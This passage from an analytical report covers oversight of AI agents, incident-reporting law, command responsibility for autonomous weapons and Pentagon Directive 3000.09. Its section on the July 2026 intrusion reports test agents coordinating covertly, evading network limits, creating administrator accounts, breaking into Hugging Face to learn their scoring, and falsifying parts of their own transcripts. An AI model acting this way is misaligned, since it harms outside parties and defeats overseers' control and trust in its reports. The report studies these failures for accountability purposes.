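Regular drills show whether all this works. The owner could set off an alarm one night without warning and measure the time until the agent's last action. Suppose the agent makes 250 payments an hour, averaging $400 each. If the person on duty takes 30 minutes to decide, another 125 payments go out, totaling $50,000. OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. At the pace above, two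 or three payments totaling about $1,000 would go out in that time. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, and most of the delay is likely to come before that. Stopping a model's output also does not stop a program that the model has already started on another computer.

### The July 2026 intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that an organisation can have alarms and skilled staff and still fail to stop its agents. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, because it built the models and decided what they could reach during its hacking tests. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

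| Date | What people at OpenAI could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
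| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the known weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement that it had suffered a break-in | They contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |
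| 23–29 July | Other copies of the model family | They reported all of them shut down on 23 July, then found one more and shut it down on 29 July |

The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, a day after testing resumed, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Several people had therefore seen part of the problem in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI's report says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

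The on-call staff in June have a reasonable defence, because hacking tests normally produce suspicious network activity. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that something had taken over one of its own services. It repaired the weaknesses it had found, but the people in charge did not yet understand that agents were working together to get around their limits, and the agents soon found another way out. OpenAI had moved from the halt to renewed approval before finishing the investigation stage of the cycle.

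Stopping the agents was also slow. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and finding the last running copy of the model family took nine days after OpenAI made the connection. The company is now building tools to halt tests by type of agent or task, and plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring using lessons from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well it would catch a different one.

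The best explanation of the agents' conduct comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that independently evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. They had worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

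Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and then carried on. Even so, choices that people made explain much of what happened. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that OpenAI's training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings.

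Agents had falsified small parts of the record of what they did in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had around 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted.

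The independent investigation explained why the agents attacked but did not cover OpenAI's own response, so the only account of why staff did not stop the agents comes from the company. Why staff did not stop them matters more for accountability, and California, which sued OpenAI in November, may get a fuller answer in court. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. These investigations and reviews should cover the decisions of the people on duty.

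### The EU's rules after a system is on sale

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The developer must also report any serious incident to the national authority. Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

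The developer must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the developer learns of the incident, but 10 days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been disrupted. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the developer first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

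A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment of whether the system complies. The Act defines this as a change after sale that the developer did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If the developer of a recruitment agent planned for certain updates and documented them, those updates need not count as substantial modifications. An employer that substantially modifies the agent takes on the developer's duties. It also takes them on if it uses an agent sold for scheduling interviews to rank applicants, because the new purpose makes the system high-risk.

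This definition suits a product that changes in distinct steps. It is harder to apply to an agent whose behaviour shifts gradually as it stores notes and takes in new data, because no single day's change looks substantial. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how their behaviour has drifted. A developer could at least save dated copies of the agent's instructions and stored notes, and run the same tests on the agent every month.

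Like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, these duties will not apply to recruitment agents until December 2027. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but that part of the law is designed mainly for models that a company puts on the market. The main model in the July intrusion was for internal research only, and The Next Web reports that the reporting rules may not cover it.

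### Deadlines and audits in three US states

Three US states have passed laws on the same subject. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) give these details:

| Law | In force | Main duty after release |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
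| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Have an independent auditor examine the company every year, starting in 2028 |

These laws apply to large developers of the most advanced models, not to ordinary deployers. New York's law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million. California's covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, according to TensorFeed, places its heaviest duties on developers above the same revenue threshold. The retailer and the manufacturer don't have to file reports under any of these laws, even if their agents lose large sums.

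A short deadline helps only if the company realises that it has an incident. If the deadlines ran from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, within both. If they ran from the alert on 27 June, New York's would have ended on 30 June, before the attack, and California's on 12 July, in the middle of it. But the responders in June did not think they had an incident to report. California's definition also focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the June events might not have counted anyway.

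An audit does not depend on the company noticing a problem. An auditor who visited OpenAI in the spring could have asked who was allowed to stop a hacking test, and whether the team that saw something odd in May had anyone to tell. But a yearly audit can soon be out of date, for the same reasons an approval can, so Illinois will still need companies to monitor their own agents between audits.

### The UK regulator's enquiries

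The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has begun to question both developers and deployers of agents. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute how they test and deploy agents, according to *AI代理自主性惹議 英國監管機構要求十大開發商強化數據保護* (2026), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒. The enquiries followed reports that agents had evaded safeguards, communicated through unauthorised channels and entered outside systems such as Hugging Face's. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said an agent's autonomy does not excuse poor compliance.

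In its call for evidence, which closed on 20 November, the ICO also asked organisations how they manage the risks that agents pose to personal data. The consultant Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, tells businesses that responsibility for an agent's use of personal data lies mostly with them, not the company that built it. By contrast, the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) holds any organisation that develops or deploys agents responsible for complying with the law.

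Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme when it launched Muse, its AI product for consumers, in the UK in November. The ICO will be able to examine the technology, the user experience and people's feedback as the product develops, without waiting for an incident report. The ICO's statement gives no deadlines or penalties for the scheme. But data protection law is binding, and it applies to a small firm's agent as well as to Meta's. If an agent leaks personal data, the company responsible for the data normally has 72 hours after learning of the leak to tell the ICO, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

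## How command responsibility applies when the actor is a machine

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military superior is criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. She can go to prison even if she gave no order and was not present, whereas a company that loses control of an AI agent may face a fine or a lawsuit. Judges developed the doctrine for soldiers, and most of its requirements assume that the subordinate is a person. This makes it harder to apply to AI agents, even though people also send agents out with general instructions and are absent when they act.

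In *Command Responsibility*, Miller imagines a weapon that finds and destroys enemy tanks by itself. Suppose a colonel sends such a drone to patrol ten kilometres of road at night, and it mistakes a bus for a tank and kills thirty civilians without anyone having chosen the bus as a target or approved the shot.

### From Yamashita to the Rome Statute

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's army in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945, when Japanese forces murdered tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. American prosecutors charged him with failing to control his troops, not with ordering the killings, and a US military commission sentenced him to death in December 1945. His lawyers said that the American advance had cut his communications, and that many of the killers in Manila were naval troops he did not control. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand in February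 1946, and the US Army hanged him that month. In a dissent, Justice Frank Murphy objected that nobody had charged Yamashita with knowing about the crimes, and that American forces had destroyed his ability to prevent them. Later treaties and courts have tried to settle how much knowledge and control a commander must have to be held responsible.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, put the doctrine in writing. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches of the laws of war by members of the armed forces and "other persons under their control", and to suppress and report any that occur. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not clear superiors who knew of it, or should have known of it from the information they had, and did not do everything feasible to stop it.

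The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tested for effective control, meaning the actual power to prevent or punish another's conduct, whatever someone's formal rank. In the Čelebići case, which concerned a prison camp in Bosnia, it convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, and acquitted Zejnil Delalić, a senior coordinator who had no power over the guards. In the 2005 Halilović case, the tribunal held that commanders are responsible for their own failure to act. The gravity of their subordinates' crimes affects how serious that failure is, but the law does not treat commanders as if they had committed the crimes themselves.

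Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains the fullest version of command responsibility. A military commander is liable for crimes that forces under her effective control commit because she failed to control them properly. She is liable only if she knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, repress them or refer them for investigation. The court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba under this article in 2016 for murder, rape and pillage by his militia in the Central African Republic. Its appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating troops in another country.

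The United States, China, Russia and Israel have not joined the ICC, so the ICTY's version of command responsibility may matter more for several of the armies most interested in AI. It reflects customary law, which binds all states.

### Why a drone is probably not a subordinate

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that command responsibility fails at its first step because superior and subordinate must both be people. The trial judges in the Bemba case listed signs of effective control, such as the power to give orders and have them obeyed, to send fighters into battle and withdraw them, and to promote or discipline them, but nobody can promote or discipline a drone.

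Other signs on the list fit machines quite well. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, discuss programs that choose and attack targets in computer networks. A commander can direct, monitor, replace and withdraw such a weapon. Like a soldier, it makes some decisions itself, within limits set by a system of command. They conclude that the law can treat it as a subordinate, although the commander controls it by technical means instead of training and discipline.

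Spadaro replies that commanders can do all this with any weapon. The colonel can also move, aim and replace a howitzer, but that doesn't make it her subordinate. In an army, authority passes from one responsible person to the next, and a machine cannot take on that responsibility. Spadaro's argument is stronger, at least under the current treaties, because the word "persons" in Article 87 is hard to apply to a drone.

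Even if a court accepted the drone as a subordinate, it would still have to find that the drone committed a crime. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and a machine has neither in the criminal-law sense. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a weapon might count as "aware" of what it senses, but they prefer the view that a wrongful act is enough. They point out that a commander doesn't have to know exactly who committed a crime, and that she must step in before the crime is complete. If a soldier with a serious mental impairment kills civilians, his commander can be liable for letting it happen even though the soldier is not to blame.

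Their argument depends on the view in Halilović that commanders answer for neglecting their own duty. Spadaro notes that most scholars and judges instead read current law as holding superiors responsible for their subordinates' crimes. The comparison with the impaired soldier is also imperfect, because the law forbids him to kill civilians and then excuses him, but it places no duties on a drone. If a subordinate's wrongful act were enough to make a commander liable, a soldier's honest mistake could also make his commander a criminal. Under current law, a soldier who fires at a bus because he sincerely believes it is a tank normally commits no war crime, so his commander has no crime to answer for.

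The colonel cannot punish the drone either. Spadaro treats this as another reason to deny that the colonel has effective control, but here Buchan and Tsagourias have a fair reply. Article 28 uses the word "repress", which the Bemba judges took to include restraining or holding back, and the colonel can do that by grounding the drone. The test of effective control also refers to the power to prevent *or* punish, so someone who can switch the drone off meets at least part of the test.

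On a strict reading, then, the case against the colonel fails for two independent reasons: the machine is not her subordinate, and it has not committed a crime.

### Control, knowledge and prevention

If a court accepted the analogy anyway, prosecutors would still have to show that the colonel had effective control when the drone attacked. That is easy if she could watch its camera and abort the shot, but much harder if enemy jamming had cut the radio link or the drone fired within a fraction of a second. Buchan and Tsagourias give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site. Natanz was not connected to the internet, so the operators could not contact the worm once it was inside.

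The doctrine therefore gets weaker as machines become more independent. A colonel who deliberately sends a drone out of radio range could argue that she had no control when it hit the bus. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that her duty to control the weapon continues after launch, and that a reasonable commander would not use a weapon she cannot control or predict. Their answer is sensible, but it shifts the blame to her decision to launch, which the law on direct liability covers better. They also accept that command responsibility would not cover a weapon pursuing a goal of its own, outside anything its commander asked for.

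The rules on knowledge differ between courts, and the difference could decide the colonel's case. The table shows how they would apply if the drone was known to confuse buses with tanks.

| Rule | A test report on the problem lies unread in her files | No report exists, because she never asked for tests |
|---|---|---|
| ICTY: she knew or "had reason to know" | Met, because the information was available to her | Not met, unless something else put her on notice |
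| Rome Statute, military commanders: she knew or "should have known" | Met | Probably met, because she had a duty to find out |
| Rome Statute, civilian superiors: they knew or consciously disregarded clear information | Met only if the superior knew of the report and ignored it | Not met |

The entry "probably met" depends on the ICC judges' 2009 pre-trial decision in Bemba's case that commanders have a duty to find out, a point the trial judges left open. If that duty exists, the colonel cannot defend herself by saying she doesn't understand software. Buchan and Tsagourias add that she would have to follow news of defects, install available updates and question the weapon's reports. But she has to know only what a reasonable commander would, and nobody can foresee every way a learning system might respond to a new place.

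She must also have failed to do something within her power. Before launch, she might have to make sure that engineers have tested the drone, limit where and when it can fire, and give it a list of protected sites. After the attack, she would have to get the fault repaired or take the drone out of service. When a cyber weapon is in an enemy network and the commander can no longer control it, Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that she may even have to warn the enemy.

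If the colonel hands over command to a major the next morning, the case law doesn't hold the major responsible for failing to deal with the bus attack, since he had no control when it happened. Buchan and Tsagourias think it should. Either way, if the major learns of the fault and keeps flying the drone, he has a warning about the next attack that the colonel may not have had about the first.

Article 28 also seems to require that the commander's failure led to the crime. The ICTY rejected any such requirement, and the ICC's judges in the Bemba case disagreed about what it means. Investigators can't test whether better supervision would have changed what soldiers did, but they sometimes can with a drone. If the colonel skipped an update, they could run the recorded images through the old and new versions of the software and see whether the new one recognises the bus, provided that someone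 has kept both versions.

### Direct liability for launching an attack

None of these obstacles matters if the colonel uses the drone to commit a crime. If she sets it to hit buses, the drone is her weapon, like a rifle, and she is guilty as the perpetrator. If she orders a captain to do it, she is liable for the order, and anyone who knowingly helps is an accomplice. The court does not need to find that the drone is a subordinate or that it committed a crime. If prosecutors prove both direct liability and command responsibility for the same acts, a court normally convicts her on the direct charge and treats her rank as a reason for a heavier sentence.

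The difficulty is the colonel's state of mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless a crime has its own rule. She must have wanted the deaths or been aware that they would happen in the ordinary course of events. In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, the ICC interpreted that awareness as virtual certainty. The colonel wanted to destroy tanks and did not expect the drone to hit a bus, so she had neither the required intent nor the required knowledge.

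She may still have been reckless, meaning she knew of an unjustified risk to civilians and took it anyway. Courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough. In 2003, in a case about the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo, the ICTY held that reckless attacks on civilians could be war crimes. In the ICC's Lubanga case, the pre-trial judges accepted a form of recklessness in 2007, but the trial judges rejected it in 2012. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, argue that courts should accept recklessness for people who use AI systems they know carry a substantial risk of unlawful harm. The wording of Article 30 counts against this proposal, because it refers to a consequence that *will* occur, not one that may.

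With machines, though, repetition can turn a risk into near-certainty. Suppose tests show that the drone fires at one in every 100 civilian vehicles it meets. If the colonel expects one bus on the road, she is taking a 1% risk. If she expects 500 civilian vehicles, the chance that the drone will fire at one or more of them is over 99%. She can hardly say that she didn't expect this, even if she doesn't know which vehicle it will fire at. Her expectation could help to prove the war crime of launching an attack in the knowledge that it will do clearly excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain. It would not prove that she was aiming at civilians, which is a different war crime.

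Israel's Lavender system raises the same question. Scharf and Bazzy cite press reports that it flagged as many as 37,000 men as potential militants and was wrong up to 10% of the time. If both figures are right, the list could have included 3,700 men with little or no connection to militants. Analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was male. Israel's military has said analysts must verify each target independently. An officer who knew the error rate could believe that any one target was probably a militant and still be almost certain that the list included civilians.

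No court has decided whether to look at each strike or at the whole list. In May 2025, Bo noted in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon system (AWS) or another AI targeting system. Bo also mentions a more basic doubt, raised by the legal scholar Paola Gaeta, about whether an attack is the commander's act at all if an autonomous weapon malfunctions and attacks civilians.

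### Proposals to fill the gap

Scharf and Bazzy take the idea of a machine subordinate further than Buchan and Tsagourias do. They would treat AI systems that only recommend targets as "digital subordinates", and count developers, procurement officers and operators among their commanders. They argue that if software chooses who appears on a target list and an analyst approves each name in seconds, the people who set the software's thresholds have more influence over who dies than the officer in the field. Courts could adopt this approach without a new treaty, and it would give those people a reason to find out what their system does.

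But international courts have held that even strong influence is not effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias themselves exclude manufacturers, developers and those who approve a weapon for military use from command responsibility. They make an exception for a programmer who shares control of an operation with its commander, which they expect to be very rare. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. Strictly speaking, that rule covers crimes and not forms of liability, but a defence lawyer would still object that treating a drone as a subordinate is an analogy.

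One of Scharf and Bazzy's examples doesn't require treating the AI as a digital subordinate. In late 2023, Israel used an experimental AI tool to analyse the phone calls of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, and estimate where he was. Officers approved a strike despite warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Because the officers chose to bomb that location knowing roughly what would happen, they could be directly liable if the strike was disproportionate, which no court has decided.

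Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the AI as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people behind it as accessories. They rely on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Katanga, who had supplied weapons to a militia that attacked the village of Bogoro. The court convicted him as an accessory because he made a significant contribution while knowing what the group intended. Similarly, a developer or commander who knowingly supplies a dangerous targeting system could be liable without choosing any target. The comparison fails because Katanga was helping people who meant to kill civilians, while the colonel's drone has no intent that she could know about. In places, Scharf and Bazzy would also extend liability to people who merely "should have known", even though Katanga's conviction was justified by what he actually knew.

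A more cautious approach treats only the people who run the machine as the commander's subordinates. Spadaro accepts this, as do Buchan and Tsagourias. If a drone operator deliberately marks a school as a tank depot, and the colonel finds out and does nothing, the colonel is liable in the ordinary way, because a human subordinate has committed a crime and can be punished. This approach fits the law as it stands but leaves out the most worrying cases. An operator who trusts a faulty system usually lacks intent too, so there is again no crime for the colonel to answer for.

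Miller instead uses the doctrine to define "meaningful human control", a phrase diplomats use in talks on autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it means. Commanders have never controlled every trigger pull, so Miller argues that they need the control that makes responsible command possible. They must understand what a weapon can do and explain it to their forces, be able to limit at least where and when it operates, and be able to investigate when it does something unexpected.

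Miller applies this to the anti-tank weapon, assuming that it mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander could limit it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little traffic and set up roadblocks to keep civilians away. Near a town, she might need a list of places it may not fire at, or a person to supervise each attack. She would also have to decide in advance whether it should carry on or stop if jamming cuts the link.

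If the weapon still does something nobody could have foreseen, Miller would excuse the commander the first time, as the law would if a guided bomb went astray. The commander must then investigate and prevent a repeat. If she keeps using the weapon without doing so, she may be criminally liable. This gives commanders clear duties without treating the weapon as a soldier.

This approach is weak because it relies on a first attack to warn the commander. If 50 drones run the same software, they could all attack buses on the same night, before anyone has reported the first attack. Updates could also introduce a new kind of error each month, and each would count as a first. Miller acknowledges that investigators may be unable to explain why an AI acted as it did. The commander would then have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. If the first attack was an accident and not a crime,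 failing to investigate it does not by itself make her liable under Article 28. Prosecutors would probably have to charge her over the next attack, using her failure to investigate the first as evidence of what she knew.

States could instead create a new offence, such as recklessly deploying an autonomous weapon or failing to supervise one. A court could then convict the colonel for what she did wrong, without finding that a machine had committed a crime, and the sentence could be lighter than for deliberate murder. Germany already has a similar offence for commanders who fail to supervise their soldiers, intentionally or through negligence. That law would need rewriting to cover machines, because it applies only if a subordinate commits a crime.

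Some scholars would go as far as imposing strict liability. Scharf and Bazzy describe a proposal by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake based on joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine under which members of a group can be guilty of each other's foreseeable crimes. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine requires the crime to be foreseeable, that a UN-backed court in Cambodia rejected its broadest form, and that the Rome Statute does not include it. They also think it would be wrong to convict people of such serious crimes without fault.

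Their practical objection is that any new international offence would require a new treaty and an amendment to the Rome Statute, at a time when states are reluctant to accept limits on their armies. Reopening the Geneva Conventions could even weaken them. This is a good argument against starting with a treaty, but any state can change its own military law, as Germany did. A national offence that punishes recklessness, with duties like Miller's to show what a careful commander does, seems better than stretching Article 28. However, it would only work if the state were willing to prosecute its own officers.

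### Whether human soldiers leave the same gap

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, doubts that machines create a special problem. Nobody is criminally responsible when a soldier kills civilians through an honest mistake, or when a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills them. On this view, an accountability gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one armies already have. Heller expects it to be smaller, because machines should eventually misidentify fewer targets than people do. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) also describes more continuity than change, since artillery, bombers and guided missiles had already distanced those who use force from those who suffer it.

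Bo agrees that the gap already exists but not that anyone has to accept it. Armies often call a death a mistake when it resulted from a series of avoidable failures. An analyst may feel pressure to give a low casualty estimate, the commander relies on it, and afterwards each can blame the other. AI also involves programmers, data labellers and testers, so even more people can say that someone else made the decisive error. Bo also thinks comparing human errors with machine errors is misleading, because most armies use humans and machines together. If an analyst takes 20 seconds to approve a wrong name from Lavender, the error is both the analyst's and the system's.

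Bo expects that as AI takes over more of the work, people will mainly supervise it, and prosecutors will charge them with failing to step in. Courts would then have to ask what risks a supervisor could foresee and understand, instead of whether she meant to kill civilians. That would be fairer than blaming whoever was closest to the machine, but only if the supervisor had enough time and information to intervene.

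An invented example shows why Heller and Bo can both be partly right. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign, and a court could convict someone for 20 of those deaths. Drones doing the same job wrongly kill 40, and nobody is criminally responsible for any of them. The number of deaths for which nobody could be convicted falls from 80 to 40, so the gap shrinks by Heller's measure. Sixty more people also survive, which matters more than any trial. But the army's officers no longer risk prison for any of the remaining deaths, so they have less reason to prevent them.

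*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) also rejects comparing humans and machines side by side, and argues that Heller expects too much of the technology. It argues that developers often train these systems on limited or unsuitable data, and that the systems' errors are hard to predict. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025) replies that human judgment in combat is also full of bias, and that no exercise can prepare soldiers for the fear of death. Refusing to compare humans and machines could mean rejecting a weapon that would kill fewer civilians.

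Heller would allow an autonomous weapon only where it complies with the laws of war at least as well as soldiers would in the same kind of fighting, and would require the state to prove this. A weapon might meet that test soon at sea, but perhaps never in a crowded city. The test is demanding, and outsiders cannot easily check whether a weapon meets it, because armies keep the error rates of their AI systems secret and, as Bo points out, there are few good statistics on how often soldiers pick the wrong target.

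## Rules on human judgment for military AI in the field

Criminal courts can try commanders only after an attack, and they can rarely convict anyone if a machine error caused the harm. Armies therefore also need rules about what people must decide before a weapon fires. The best-known are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which governs how American forces design, approve and use weapons that can select their own targets.

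### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It lets American forces use such weapons, but requires designers to build them so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop for every strike. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who worked on the text, told reporters that it does not prohibit developing any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

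Users of a semi-autonomous weapon intend it to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The colonel's drone, which mistook a bus for a tank, could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how she uses it. If she picks out a column of eight tanks and sends the drone after it, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if nobody watches it fire. If she sends it to attack any tanks it finds along ten kilometres of road, it is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

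In the second case, the colonel exercises her judgment before the launch, when she chooses the road and the hours. The drone must finish its attacks within the time and area she intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more instructions. Its operators must be able to understand what it will do, see its status and switch its functions off. Anyone who authorises or operates it must take appropriate care and obey the laws of war.

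### Senior review and its exemptions

Three senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer in the country, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

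The first review covers the design, including the risk to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, the officials must verify that the weapon has been tested realistically, including against possible enemy action, and that the operators' training and controls let them exercise judgment. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it acts in unintended ways, and that someone will watch for changes in its surroundings, data and use. If tests showed that the drone confuses buses with tanks, this process should bring the problem to three of the Pentagon's most senior people before any colonel receives the drone.

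Many systems skip this review, and some fall outside the directive altogether.

| System | Senior review | Rest of the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon that hunts for tanks | Required twice | Applies |
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | Not required | Applies |
| Supervised autonomous gun that protects a crewed ship or a base from incoming missiles | Not required | Applies |
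| Supervised autonomous weapon that protects uncrewed vehicles or vessels from other objects | Not required | Applies |
| Autonomous jammer that disables equipment without lethal or physical force | Not required | Applies |
| Cyber weapon, mine, unarmed vehicle or software that is not a weapon | Not required | Does not apply |

The exemption for defensive guns makes sense because their targets are objects and a supervisor can stop them. The exclusion of cyber capabilities is harder to justify. An AI agent that broke into an enemy's network and chose which machines to disable would need no approval under this directive, although the laws of war would still apply. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can already carry out attacks that no person directed, and a mistake could shut down a hospital.

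The line between the first two rows depends on what the military intends. A drone whose software could find targets by itself may still count as semi-autonomous if its users mean to send it only against targets they have selected. If jamming cut the radio link and a unit then wanted to let the drone choose its own targets, the regional commander would have to make sure that the senior officials had approved that use, and there may be no time to ask during a battle. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

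The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to report waivers to the congressional defence committees, describing the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. But a weapon that officials classify as exempt needs no waiver, so Congress would not learn of it from these reports. The directive does call for a written record of why a weapon is exempt, which an inspector could later check.

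A modified weapon may need both reviews again if the change is substantial enough to take it outside what the officials approved. The directive lists new algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures as changes that can require this. If the officials approved the drone for use against tanks in open desert, a version for city streets would need a new review, and so would one that also attacks lorries.

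The directive also requires tests after each change to confirm that critical safety features still work. But it sets no expiry date for an approval, so small updates can add up without a new review.

### The overdue revision

Directive 3000.09 may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and requires a review every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but by early December there was still no public sign of a revision, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force. The Pentagon could have finished the revision without announcing it, since it discloses little about how it applies the directive.

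The case for yearly reviews is good, because the Pentagon previously had to reissue, update or cancel a directive only every ten years, and a text from January 2023 predates most of today's AI agents. The objection is to the speed and purpose of this revision. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, a former Marine, asked the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, whether anyone had analysed how changes made in 90 days might endanger American troops. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases to US forces. An enemy that knew this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

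The revision may also affect contracts with AI companies. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon took what Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon refers to existing policy requirements for human control. Unless the agreement fixes the wording of those requirements, loosening the directive could also weaken the contract's limits.

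The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, which should start operating by 1 October 2027. The memo, dated 30 November, sets a 7 January deadline for choosing a commander. Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, according to the memo.

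### The Senate's proposed rules

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the yearly defense bill. The committee supports these weapons and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but the draft would add several duties and write the existing review process into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer change it by rewriting a directive.

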